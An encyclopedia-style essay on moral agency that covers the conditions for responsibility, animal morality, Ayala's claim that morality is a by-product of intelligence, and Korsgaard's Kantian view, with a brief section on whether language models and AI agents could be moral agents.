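# Moral agency: whether morality sets humans apart, and whether artificial agents could have it

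## What a moral agent is

A moral agent is a being that can act on its understanding of right and wrong and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Competent adult humans are the standard example. Many philosophers and biologists think they are the only example so far, although some argue that other social animals also qualify. People are asking again whether humans are the only moral agents now that software can hold conversations and carry out tasks.

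Moral agency raises two questions. The first is what humans have that makes them subject to moral demands when a wolf or a newborn is not, and the second is whether something people build could have it too. The second is hard to answer without a view on the first. If the distinctive thing is a sort of intelligence, an ability to foresee what an act will bring about, compare outcomes and choose, then a machine might have it, at least in principle. If it is a capacity to feel, or a place in the relationships in which people resent, thank and forgive each other, then intelligence would not be enough by itself. Machines are also an awkward test because they can have some of the abilities that develop together in an ordinary human childhood without having the others. For example, a program can write a good essay on why promises bind, but whether it could make a promise is an open question.

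### Agents, patients and subjects

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change, such as acid that corrodes metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the standard view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and an act is intentional when the right mental states, typically a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, cause it in the right way. If someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar she didn't know was there, she turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally, even though she does both with one hand movement.

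A thermostat shows how broad the loose sense is. It registers that a room is cold and switches on the heating. We can even predict its behaviour by supposing that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees and "believes" that the room is colder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance, and he held that successful prediction justifies ascribing beliefs and desires to a system. Most defenders of the standard view also require internal states that really represent the world. Whichever side is right about agency, nobody blames a thermostat or owes it anything, though smashing one may wrong its owner. *Moral status* explains the parallel case of cars and paintings by their lack of interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for them.

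An infant is a moral patient, a being to which moral agents can owe something for its own sake, because things can go very badly for it. Hurting a baby wrongs the baby, whatever it also does to the parents. But the baby is not a moral agent, because it has no grasp of right and wrong to act on. What others owe a child does not simply grow with the child's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* reports that most people give infants the same full moral status as adults, and that a seven-year-old has that status even though adults may overrule some of her choices for her own good. It has proved very difficult to explain why infants should have this status and most animals should not, and the entry finds that none of the theories it surveys fully succeeds.

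A dog is a moral patient too, since there is reason to spare it pain for its own sake. It may also be a moral subject, a further category that the philosopher Mark Rowlands proposed. Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, defined a moral subject as a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. In one of his cases, from the IAI essay *Can animals be moral*, a car in Chile left a dog unconscious on a busy highway, and its companion, another dog, wove through the traffic and dragged it to the side. If concern for the injured dog moved the companion, then the companion was a moral subject, but still not a moral agent. In an IAI interview, *Animal Morality*, Rowlands said that holding animals responsible makes no sense, and he called the medieval practice of putting them on trial silly. Opponents of his category reply that a creature unable to examine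 its own motives has no moral motives.

A competent adult fits all of these descriptions. She acts intentionally, moral considerations sometimes move her, others can hold her responsible, and others have obligations to her in turn. But moral agency need not have a sharp boundary. According to Hooley's *Moral Animals?*, Rowlands goes on to treat a being as a moral agent to the extent that it understands what it is doing, the likely consequences, and how to evaluate both. On this account, a typical child is less of a moral agent than a typical adult, and a being below some threshold of understanding is not responsible at all.

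### Helping, judging and being responsible

In 1996 a three-year-old boy climbed the wall of the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois and fell about twenty feet on to concrete. A gorilla named Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, growled at gorillas that came near and carried him to a gate where staff were waiting. Her behaviour was helpful, but whether it was more than that depends on why she did it. Hooley mentions that she may have treated the unconscious boy as a toy, because keepers had trained her in mothering with stuffed toys. The philosopher Tom Sorell makes the general point in IAI's *Sorell vs Rowlands* that an act can prevent harm without being done for that reason, and that morality requires the right reasons as well as the right results.

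Judging that something is right or wrong is different from helping. Someone who reads about a bribe can judge that it was wrong without helping anyone. Handing in a lost wallet helps its owner, even if the finder acts out of habit and makes no moral judgement. A person can also make a moral judgement without being moved by it, and philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths do this.

The word "responsible" has a causal sense and a moral one. A storm can be responsible for a flood, but only in the causal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates the two senses with two cases. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who has those capacities may flip a switch and set off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame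 for it. She is still a moral agent, because a moral agent is the sort of creature that can be responsible for what it does, even if it isn't responsible for some particular thing.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, distinguishes the capacity to identify moral considerations and reach a fitting judgement, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and the capacity to be harmed or wronged. These distinctions matter when people infer moral ability from behaviour, especially with machines that produce language. Good answers to moral questions are at most evidence about judgement, and do not settle whether a machine can act for moral reasons or bear responsibility.

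### Knowledge and control

Most theories agree on two conditions for being responsible for a particular act. The agent must understand what it is doing (the knowledge condition), and the act must be up to the agent (the control condition). On the usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient. The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list dissenting philosophers, including some who treat knowledge as a part of control and others who deny that there is a distinct knowledge condition.

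Honest ignorance is the everyday excuse that appeals to knowledge. John, a new employee at a gym, presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. Spelled out in full, the knowledge condition might require him to be aware of four things:

- what he is doing (starting a treadmill with Mary on it)
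- its moral significance
- its likely consequences
- the alternatives open to him, such as leaving the button alone.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John ignored an obvious warning sign above the button, or threw away the instruction booklet without reading it, most philosophers would say his ignorance is his own fault and excuses him little or not at all.

Philosophers disagree about how demanding the condition is. Some think John must believe that his act is wrong. Others think he need only be aware of what makes it wrong, that it will hurt Mary, even if the word "wrong" never occurs to him. "Knowledge" may also be too strong a word. In an example of Gideon Rosen's, a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. Dorfman did not strictly know that it was arsenic, since he had no good reason to trust the chemist,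 but he is no less to blame. Philosophers also disagree about whether the awareness has to be conscious at the time. Most people would blame a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong thing, even though the babysitter has no conscious thought of the danger.

Those who insist on conscious awareness face a regress, which Michael Zimmerman turned into an argument. John is to blame for acting in ignorance only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for being ignorant only if his ignorance came from an earlier blameworthy act, such as throwing away the booklet. But that act must also meet the knowledge condition, so the chain of blame must end in a wrong he committed knowingly. Often there may be no such wrong. Zimmerman and his allies conclude that far fewer people are blameworthy than people commonly think, while their critics take this conclusion as a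 reason to relax the knowledge condition.

Sleepwalking is a familiar example of someone lacking control over his actions. If a man knocks a vase on to his sister's foot while sleepwalking, he has hurt her, but nobody who believes he was asleep blames him. However, a sleepwalker also does not know what he is doing, so compulsion isolates the lack of control better. A person with a truly irresistible urge may know exactly what she is doing, and that it is wrong, and still be unable to stop.

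It is much harder to say what control is. One natural answer is that the agent could have done otherwise. Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, poses a problem for this answer. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists, who think we can be responsible even if determinism is true, have several replies, including an influential one from Harry Frankfurt in 1969. Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of refusing. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could tell in advance what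 Jones would do. If something already determined the decision, opponents of compatibilism will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing did, perhaps he could have decided differently.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on Frankfurt's case, and their account has shaped much later work. They argue that control depends on whether the process that produces an act responds to reasons. A person under hypnosis would behave the same way whatever reasons there were against it, so she lacks control. Jones's ordinary deliberation would have responded to a good enough reason, even though Black would then have stepped in. The process need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an intelligible pattern and include responses to some moral reasons.

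### Reactive attitudes

Another approach starts from how people respond to each other. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) observed that having your hand trodden on may hurt just as much when the other person stumbled while trying to help as when he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt brings a certain kind of resentment. He called such responses to people's goodwill, ill will or indifference reactive attitudes. They include resentment and gratitude at how others treat oneself, indignation at how they treat third parties, and guilt at one's own conduct. All of them rest on a demand for a reasonable degree of regard. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are pleas that the person did not flout this demand, and he can still be resented if he flouts it in future. "He's only a child" is a plea that the demand should not apply to him in the usual way. Towards small children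 and the severely deranged, people tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train someone. Strawson thought you could fight with such a person but not quarrel with him. Gary Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse, which applies to moral agents, and the second an exemption, which applies to beings such as infants that are not yet moral agents.

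Strawson's approach leaves a dispute about whether being responsible or being held responsible comes first. On one reading, being responsible just is having a certain place in the practice of holding people responsible, not a fact that people discover before they hold each other responsible. Fischer and Ravizza object that this could put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism, however unfair they were. R. Jay Wallace accepts that facts about responsibility depend on the practice, but argues that the practice contains a commitment to fairness, which critics can appeal to.

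### Language models and AI agents

The artificial systems most discussed today as possible moral agents are language models and AI agents. A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A model can develop a good deal of internal structure by learning to predict. In one experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Whether such structure amounts to understanding is disputed.

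An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools to reach a goal. Today it is usually built around a language model. The model requests an action, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool", because people set the goals and limits of these systems, and because a system can work with some independence without having human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Calling software an "AI agent" describes what it does, but leaves open whether it is a moral agent or even acts intentionally.

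Arguments about whether humans, animals or machines are moral agents keep returning to five criteria:

- choice: whether the being selects between courses of action, and whether the selection is up to it
- foresight: whether it can anticipate what its acts will lead to
- consciousness: whether there is anything it feels like to be that being, and whether this matters
- response to moral reasons: whether it does the right thing because of what makes it right
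- responsibility: whether others can fittingly praise it, blame it or demand better of it.

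## Ayala's argument that morality is a by-product of human intelligence

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala explained human morality mainly by foresight and choice. In a series of papers that includes *The Difference of Being Human* (2010), he argued that natural selection made humans intelligent and that the moral sense arose as a by-product of that intelligence. By the moral sense he meant the capacity to judge actions right or wrong, whatever rules a person judges by. Darwin, whom Ayala thought he was following, gave social feelings a much larger role, and several of the difficulties in Ayala's argument come from his leaving them out.

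### Darwin on conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with "well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and help them. If the animal also had a powerful memory, it would keep recalling its past actions, including those in which a stronger but briefer desire had overcome the social instinct. For example, a monkey with a human-like memory that snatched food from a companion would later look back on the act with dissatisfaction, because its hunger would soon pass and be hard to recall vividly, while its attachment to the companion would persist. Darwin thought that conscience begins this way. Language would then let the community express a common opinion about how its members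 ought to act, and habit would strengthen their obedience to it.

Darwin did not expect every such animal to share our morals. If humans grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution. Darwin doubted this and pointed to human societies that practised infanticide.

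In *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, the historian Piers Hale (2021) argues that Darwin gave social feeling such a large role in response to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently but in 1869 publicly doubted that it could explain the human mind and morality. Most earlier writers had traced morality to self-interested reasoning, but Darwin traced it to the affection between parents and children, and thought that reason shaped it later. He also thought that natural selection had strengthened sympathy, because communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish and raise the most offspring.

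### The argument in steps

Ayala quoted Darwin's proposition, social instincts included, but concluded from it that the moral sense is a necessary consequence of high intellectual powers. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has a moral sense only if it can anticipate the consequences of its actions, make value judgements, and choose between courses of action.
2. Each of these abilities depends on an advanced intelligence, which humans have and no other living species has.
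3. Natural selection favoured this intelligence because it helped our ancestors to make and use tools.
4. Judging actions right or wrong would not in itself have helped anyone to survive or reproduce, so natural selection did not favour it directly.
5. A being intelligent enough to have the three abilities will make moral judgements.
6. Therefore the moral sense arose as a necessary consequence of human intelligence, and only humans have it.

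The fifth step is not explicit in the 2010 paper, but the conclusion depends on it. If a being could have all three abilities and still lack a moral sense, the moral sense would not be a necessary consequence of intelligence.

### Foresight, value and choice

Ayala explains all three conditions with the example of someone who shoots an enemy. Pulling the trigger becomes a moral action only because of its consequences, and only if the shooter can anticipate that the bullet will hit and kill.

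Ayala connects this foresight with tools. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands to make and handle things. Someone who makes a knife has to see it as a thing for cutting, which means picturing a future use. Individuals who were better at connecting means with ends made better tools and left more descendants, so the ability grew over several million years. Ayala offers this as the best hypothesis available, but there are others. According to Hale, Wallace suggested in 1864 that selection had acted on people's capacity to act together, their sympathy, and a sense of right that restrained them from preying on each other. If Wallace was even partly right, selection favoured some moral abilities, which the third step of Ayala's argument leaves out.

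The second condition is that the shooter must see his enemy's death as better or worse than the enemy's survival. If he were indifferent, Ayala says, the action would have no ethical character. Ayala thinks all value judgements, whether moral, aesthetic, economic or gastronomic, require abstraction, because to compare two things a person has to see them as members of general classes.

The third condition is that the shooter must be able to choose not to pull the trigger. Digesting food, for example, doesn't make anyone good or wicked, because nobody chooses to do it. Intelligence matters here because it lets a person imagine several courses of action and pick one based on its likely results.

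Ayala's statement of the first condition is too strict in one place. He writes that an action has an ethical dimension only if the agent *does* anticipate the consequences. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy doesn't anticipate the harm, but most people would still blame her. Ayala's official condition requires only the ability to anticipate consequences, which she had.

The condition about choice is harder to defend. Ayala knows that philosophers dispute whether free will exists, and he offers two pieces of what he calls commonsense evidence for it: people experience their choices as genuine, and they can consider alternatives before they act. Neither shows that more than one alternative was really open. In an example from John Locke, a man wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays, unaware that the door is locked. He thinks he could leave, but he can't.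 People might likewise be wrong to think they could have decided differently, since they are unaware of most of what happens in their brains when they decide. And someone could consider five alternatives even if earlier events had already settled which one she would pick.

Ayala adds that morality would be an illusion without free will, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the shooter has enough control if his deliberation responds to reasons. This kind of control would also suit Ayala's argument better, because intelligence helps people weigh reasons, but it's hard to see how it could free them from causal laws.

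### Moral sense and moral codes

Morality can mean the moral sense, which is the disposition to judge actions, or moral codes, which are the norms by which groups judge them. Ayala thinks scientists and philosophers have often misunderstood each other about whether morality is biological because they did not separate the two. Scientists who call it biological usually mean the moral sense, while philosophers who call it cultural usually mean the codes, and point out how much these differ between societies. Ayala compares morality to language. Human biology explains why people can learn to speak, but not why one person speaks Spanish and another Chinese.

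In Ayala's view, moral codes are products of cultural evolution. Ideas pass between unrelated people as well as from parents to children, so a code can change within a generation. Many people in Western countries have come to see smoking as a moral matter and have stopped seeing divorce as one. Biology sets only loose limits. A society whose code ran wholly against human nature would not last long, and virtually every code endorses parental care. But Ayala (1987) pointed out in *The Biological Roots of Morality* that loving your neighbour as yourself often does nothing to spread your genes. If spreading your genes were the standard of morality, the supreme duty would be to have as many children as possible.

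This distinction is useful, and it doesn't depend on the rest of his argument. But we cannot use the comparison with language to decide whether the moral sense is an adaptation, meaning a trait that natural selection favoured for what it does. A capacity can be part of human biology whether it is an adaptation or a by-product, and the same dispute exists about language. According to Pölzler (2017), in *Are moral judgements adaptations?*, the linguist Noam Chomsky thought that the ability to acquire a language is innate but is better regarded as a by-product of a large and complex brain.

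### Altruism and the threshold

Many animals behave in ways that improve another animal's chances of survival and reproduction but reduce their own. Zebras protect young that are not theirs, a prairie dog that gives an alarm call draws the coyote's attention to itself, and sterile worker bees spend their lives raising the queen's offspring. Biologists call this altruism. Ayala distinguishes it from moral altruism, which means accepting a loss or risk out of regard for someone else. Biological altruism depends only on the effects of a behaviour, so a bee can be altruistic in this sense without caring about anything.

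Animals that risk their lives for others should leave fewer descendants, so biological altruism needs an explanation. Kin selection explains much of it. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that leads an animal to protect its relatives can spread if it helps other carriers more than it harms the protector. Ayala concludes that biological and moral altruism have completely different causes, since biological altruism comes from kin selection and moral altruism from regard for others.

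This conclusion doesn't follow. Regard for others explains what moves a person to help, while kin selection explains why creatures of a certain kind exist. A father who sits up all night with a sick child is moved by concern for the child, and natural selection may well be why fathers feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that kin selection, reciprocity and selection between groups, which explain biological altruism, might also explain how psychological altruism (caring about others' welfare for their own sake) evolved. So the distinction doesn't support Ayala's further claim, in *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics* (2009), that ethical behaviour has no causal connection with the social behaviour of animals.

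Darwin was much readier than Ayala to connect animal behavior with morality. He called an old baboon that came down a hillside to rescue a young one from a pack of dogs "a true hero", and he thought dogs have something very like a conscience, since they won't steal food while their master is away. Ayala asked whether Darwin meant "hero" literally or as a metaphor. He attributed loyalty and apparent guilt in dogs to genes or training. In 1987 he wrote that animals meet none of the three conditions for ethical behavior. At a later talk, described in Santa Clara University's *Biological Evolution and Moral Conscience*, he said that animals are not self-aware enough to know that they exist as individuals, and that evidence to the contrary is "not real science".

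Ayala reconciles this sharp line with gradual evolution by proposing a threshold. Water warms gradually but begins to boil at 100°C. Similarly, he thinks, intelligence grew gradually, but the capacity for ethics appeared only when our ancestors could form abstract concepts and anticipate the future. He does not know when this happened, but suggests that it may have come with creative language.

The comparison with boiling water shows how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, but it doesn't show that morality arose at a threshold. There are reasons to doubt that it did, because the three abilities come in degrees. One creature may foresee the next minute and another the next year. Children acquire these abilities little by little, and there is no clear day on which a child begins to judge right and wrong. Even water turns to vapour well below 100°C, though more slowly. Experiments are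 needed to find out whether other animals have any of the three abilities to some degree.

### Is intelligence enough?

In 1987 Ayala called his three conditions "necessary, and jointly sufficient" for ethical behaviour. By 2010 he was calling them only necessary, which is a much weaker claim. It implies that intelligence made morality possible, but that something else must explain why humans developed it.

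A separate problem with the stronger claim of 1987 is that a burglar can use all three abilities without having any view about whether burglary is wrong. When he plans a break-in, he foresees that the owners will be away on Friday, prefers the jewellery to the television, and chooses between the window and the back door. Most burglars do have views about whether burglary is wrong, but their planning abilities don't explain why. Ayala could reply that by "value judgements" he means moral ones. The conditions would then be sufficient, but only because one of them already contains what he set out to explain. He would also have to show that moral valuing comes from abstraction, which only enables people to compare outcomes and doesn't make them care what happens to anyone else.

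The argument also shifts between the conditions for being judged and the conditions for judging. The shooting example concerns what must be true of the shooter for his act to be open to moral assessment. Someone who watches the shooting on film and thinks it was murder is also exercising a moral sense, but she foresaw nothing and had no choice to make. Foresight and choice therefore look more like conditions for being responsible for an act than for judging one. Yet Ayala is explaining the evolution of the moral sense, which he says consists of judging actions and not of performing them, so his conditions fit moral agency better than the moral sense.

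Sympathy is also missing from the list, although Ayala defines moral behaviour as the actions of a person who takes into account "in a sympathetic way" their impact on others. He attributes empathy to intelligence, which allows people to understand what benefits or harms others and how they feel about it. But he also grants that incipient forms of empathy seem to exist in other animals, which in his view lack the required intelligence. Understanding a feeling is also different from caring about it, since a skilled torturer can understand a victim's pain very well without sympathizing.

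The philosopher Andrés Richart is sympathetic to the by-product view, but he gives emotions a role in it. In *El origen evolutivo de la agencia moral* (2016), he describes two layers. The first contains emotions such as guilt, shame and sympathy, as well as empathy and the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Humans share much of this layer with other species. The second contains reason, language, imagination and abstract thought, which turn feelings of approval and dislike into moral judgements. In *Being Nice Is Not a Building Block of Morality*, Flack and de Waal find the idea of two layers in David Hume and Adam Smith. Richart thinks moral agency appeared when the two layers came together, and that natural selection did not favour moral agency itself.

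Richart cites psychopathy as evidence that reason alone is not enough for moral agency. Psychopaths can reason, but in his view their lack of normal social emotion prevents them from being full moral agents. This is good evidence that intelligence is not enough, but weaker evidence about the moral sense, because psychopaths may judge that acts are wrong and not care.

Other defenders of the by-product view also appeal to more than intelligence. Richart reports that Shaun Nichols derives moral judgement from innate emotional responses to suffering combined with an innate ability to understand rules, and that Jesse Prinz derives it from emotions, imitation and abstract thought. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz (2007) calls his account messier than the one given by those who think morality is innate. These accounts avoid Ayala's difficulty with the burglar, since the burglar's plans involve no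 feeling for his victims. But they also bring the by-product view closer to its rival. If sympathy is part of morality, and natural selection favoured sympathy because it helped groups to live together, as Darwin believed, then selection for social life contributed a good deal to morality.

### Does moral judgement bring an advantage?

Ayala rejects the view that the capacity for moral judgement is itself an adaptation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most common view. His *Evolution and Value* (2014) begins with a statement of that view by the biologist G. G. Simpson, who held that humans need their "ethicizing" to succeed in their way of life. Ayala's main reason for rejecting it, the fourth step of his argument, is that how people act may affect how many descendants they leave, but merely passing judgement seems unlikely to.

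This reason would rule out far too much. Seeing that a snake is dangerous, for example, prevents bites only because people who see the danger step back. Ayala likewise argues that natural selection favoured the ability to perceive tools as tools because that perception led people to make and use them. If he credits the perception of tools with the behaviour it leads to, he should do the same for the perception of wrongs.

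Pölzler points out that whether moral judgements affect behaviour depends partly on what a moral judgement is. Internalists hold that a person who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it, while externalists hold that she could have none. The adaptation view is easier to defend if internalism is true, because moral judgements would then always bring some motivation. But externalists can accept it too. Natural selection works on averages, so it would be enough if people who judged an act wrong usually became less likely to do it.

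In *Response to Williams*, Ruse argues that morality is an adaptation that makes people social, and that being social makes them fitter. The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks that moral judgements made our ancestors help each other more reliably. For example, a hunter who thinks that hoarding meat is wrong may share it even on days when he doesn't feel generous. Pölzler describes several ways that helping could have benefited the helper: the people helped were often relatives, they might return the favour, and others might reward someone known to be helpful.

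A plausible account of how morality was useful is not evidence that natural selection favoured it. Doing favours in the hope of a return is worthwhile only if the same people keep meeting, and nobody knows how often our ancestors did. Richart adds that a moral sense would have had to work better than whatever already kept the peace, although he notes that moral agents may create new problems that only morality can solve. Smyth (2017) observes that moral judgement may reduce social tension in some settings and inflame it in others. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about Joyce's hypothesis and a similar one of Sharon Street's. Ayala's fourth step may therefore be true, even though he gives a bad reason for it.

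Ayala also partly retracts this claim. If moral judgement leads people to cooperate more or commit fewer crimes, he writes, the moral sense "could eventually become an adaptation". Until then he calls it an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one reason and later came to serve another. Feathers are the usual example, since they seem to have kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. But Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba, who introduced the term, applied it only to traits that now increase fitness. Richart, who uses their definition, classes Ayala among those who think the moral sense is a by-product with no such benefit. On that reading, it is not an exaptation but a by-product like the colour of blood. If the moral sense does increase fitness, the fourth step needs qualifying.

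The concession narrows the disagreement over whether morality is a by-product or an adaptation. In a passage that Richart quotes, Joyce says that a by-product becomes an adaptation in its own right once selection has developed it for a new use, and that practically every adaptation began as a by-product of something. Ayala could then be right about how the first moral judgements arose but wrong about why people today have such a strong tendency to make them.

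Arvan (2021), in *Morality as an Evolutionary Exaptation*, defends the exaptation view differently. He argues that the brain capacities behind moral thinking evolved for various reasons, many unrelated to cooperation, and that people learned to put them to social use. Societies then passed down the resulting norms, and each new generation learns moral thinking much as it might learn to read sheet music or ride a bicycle. This version doesn't depend on the fifth step of Ayala's argument, since nobody thinks that intelligent beings inevitably learn to read music. However, it gives up the claim that morality is a necessary part of human nature, which was one of the main things Ayala wanted to establish.

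### Genes and culture together

Researchers including Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Jonathan Haidt think that the moral sense and moral codes evolved together. On this theory, called gene–culture coevolution, early human groups differed in their customs, such as how much loyalty or sympathy they expected, and a group's customs affected which of its members did well. In a band that shuns cheats, someone prone to guilt is more likely to keep his place and raise children there, so genes that contribute to guilt become more common. People with stronger moral emotions can then sustain more demanding customs, and the cycle repeats. In Ayala's account of the theory, this process may have started as early as *Homo habilis*, long before modern humans.

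Ayala's own remarks about altruism take him part of the way towards gene–culture coevolution. Within an animal population, he explains, selfish individuals benefit from others' altruism without making sacrifices themselves, so they outbreed the altruists. A population of altruists might do better than a population of egoists, but individuals reproduce much faster than populations do, so selfishness usually spreads. Humans are an exception because they understand that altruism benefits everyone, and can protect it with laws. But a group that punishes selfishness changes which of its members prosper. If it does so for enough generations, and the relevant dispositions are partly heritable, the result is gene–culture coevolution.

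Against the theory, Ayala argues that moral codes vary enormously between societies and can change very quickly. If genes and culture had evolved together, he says, we should expect morality to be more nearly universal.

The distinction between moral sense and moral codes makes this a weak reply. Coevolution could have given humans a capacity for guilt and a readiness to enforce their group's rules without fixing what most of those rules are. Similarly, the existence of thousands of languages doesn't show that the capacity for language has no evolutionary history of its own. Pölzler finds the same mistake in Prinz's reply to Joyce. Joyce had argued that people everywhere make moral judgements. Prinz answered with a list of societies that accepted slavery, headhunting or cannibalism, which shows only that moral judgements differ between societies. Even a trait that some people lack may be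 an adaptation. Calluses, for example, evolved to protect the skin but form only where something rubs it.

The theory starts from differences between groups, so their existence can hardly count against it. The reply has more force against the claim that selection fixed particular values, such as patriotism or fidelity, because we would then expect to find those values nearly everywhere. But Ayala thinks that norms against killing and stealing, and norms about honouring parents, are widespread and perhaps universal, so some of the evidence counts against his reply even here.

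The coevolution theory could still be false. It describes events that took place in small groups over hundreds of thousands of years, and emotions do not fossilize. The philosopher Louise Antony raised this problem in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* when she reviewed *A Better Ape*, a later account by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. She objected that they lacked direct evidence for their claims. For instance, they had written that grandmothers, aunts and fathers took on more childcare among late humans, but Antony found no direct evidence about family life in the book they cited. Kumar and Campbell replied in *Response to Louise Antony* that they relied on several kinds of evidence pointing the same way, and aimed to say how morality probably evolved. Their method is reasonable for events this remote, but the evidence supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories explain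 it less well.

Ayala's theory and the coevolution theory both predict that moral judgement will exist in every society, so its universality would not decide between them. Universal traits can also be by-products, as navels are of umbilical cords, and nearly universal ones, such as wearing clothes, need not be inherited. Pölzler describes two ways to show that moral judgement is not a by-product of some other ability. The first is to find people who make moral judgements but lack that ability, which is unpromising for general intelligence because it is about as universal as morality. The second is to show that the ability could not have produced moral judgement by itself. Whether this can be shown for intelligence depends on what moral judgement is. If it is only a comparison of outcomes for other people, intelligence alone might produce it, but if it includes a concern for those people,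 or a sense that one ought to act whatever one happens to want, Ayala's three abilities do not explain it.

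## Whether moral action requires reflecting on one's own motives

Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant think the core of morality is the sense that one ought to do something, whatever one wants. In their view, people have this sense because they can step back from a motive and ask whether to act on it. A dog that rescues another dog cannot do this, so on the Kantian view it is not acting morally, however kind it is. Rowlands thinks Kantians expect too much of reflection, and that a creature can act for moral reasons without examining its motives.

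### Asking "should I?"

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) gives a modern version of the Kantian account that begins with what humans and other animals share. Every action, she thinks, involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is whatever makes it occur to an animal to act, and the animal perceives it as, for example, edible or dangerous. The principle determines what the animal then does. A cat's principle is to chase small scurrying things, so a passing mouse gives it an incentive to chase. If a person's principle is to help people in need, a stranger's need gives her an incentive to help. An animal's principles are its instincts, which for Korsgaard include learned responses as well as inborn ones. For example, a puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as things to avoid.

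Korsgaard does not think perceptions simply cause animals to move. The smell of a pie in the oven may make someone's mouth water and may also make them walk to the kitchen. Only the walk is an action, because the person takes it to be an appropriate response to the smell. Korsgaard thinks animals have a primitive version of this sense of what is appropriate, though she admits it is hard to say what this version consists of.

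A rational animal, in her sense, is also aware of its own inclinations. It knows that it feels like acting in a certain way because it is afraid or wants something. It can therefore ask, "But should I?" Kant's example is a man who needs to borrow money and knows that he can't repay it, but also that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to. He wants to make the promise, but has enough conscience to ask whether it would be wrong. Kant thought the man could find out by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. They couldn't, because if everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them. If this answer stops the man from promising, his own judgement about what he ought to do has governed his behaviour.

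This ability is different from the intelligence that Ayala thought made humans moral. Korsgaard calls an animal intelligent if it can learn new responses from experience, and she thinks people often confuse this with rationality. The burglar uses intelligence to plan his break-in, and he uses reason, in her sense, if he asks himself whether wanting the jewellery is a good enough reason to take it. She believes only humans can ask such questions, but she says this is an empirical matter and other rational species may exist. She also counts infants as rational beings whose reason has not developed yet, so she draws the boundary between kinds of creature.

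### The form of a motive and its content

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) uses the term "normative self-government" for the capacity to be moved to act by the thought that one ought to. She argues that biologists who look for the beginnings of morality in animals' altruism have neglected this capacity. They study the content of motives, which is what someone is moved to do, such as helping or sharing. Normative self-government belongs to the form of a motive, which is the way it leads someone to act.

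Suppose two people visit a sick neighbour. One is fond of him and feels like going. The other would rather stay at home, but goes because she thinks she ought to keep him company. Their motives have the same content, but only the second visitor's motive has the form that interests Korsgaard. Motives with very different content can also have this form. A judge who sends a man to prison because she thinks she must is governing herself normatively, although she isn't being altruistic. More examples of animals helping each other would not persuade Korsgaard that they are moral, because the examples would be evidence about the content of the animals' motives, not their form.

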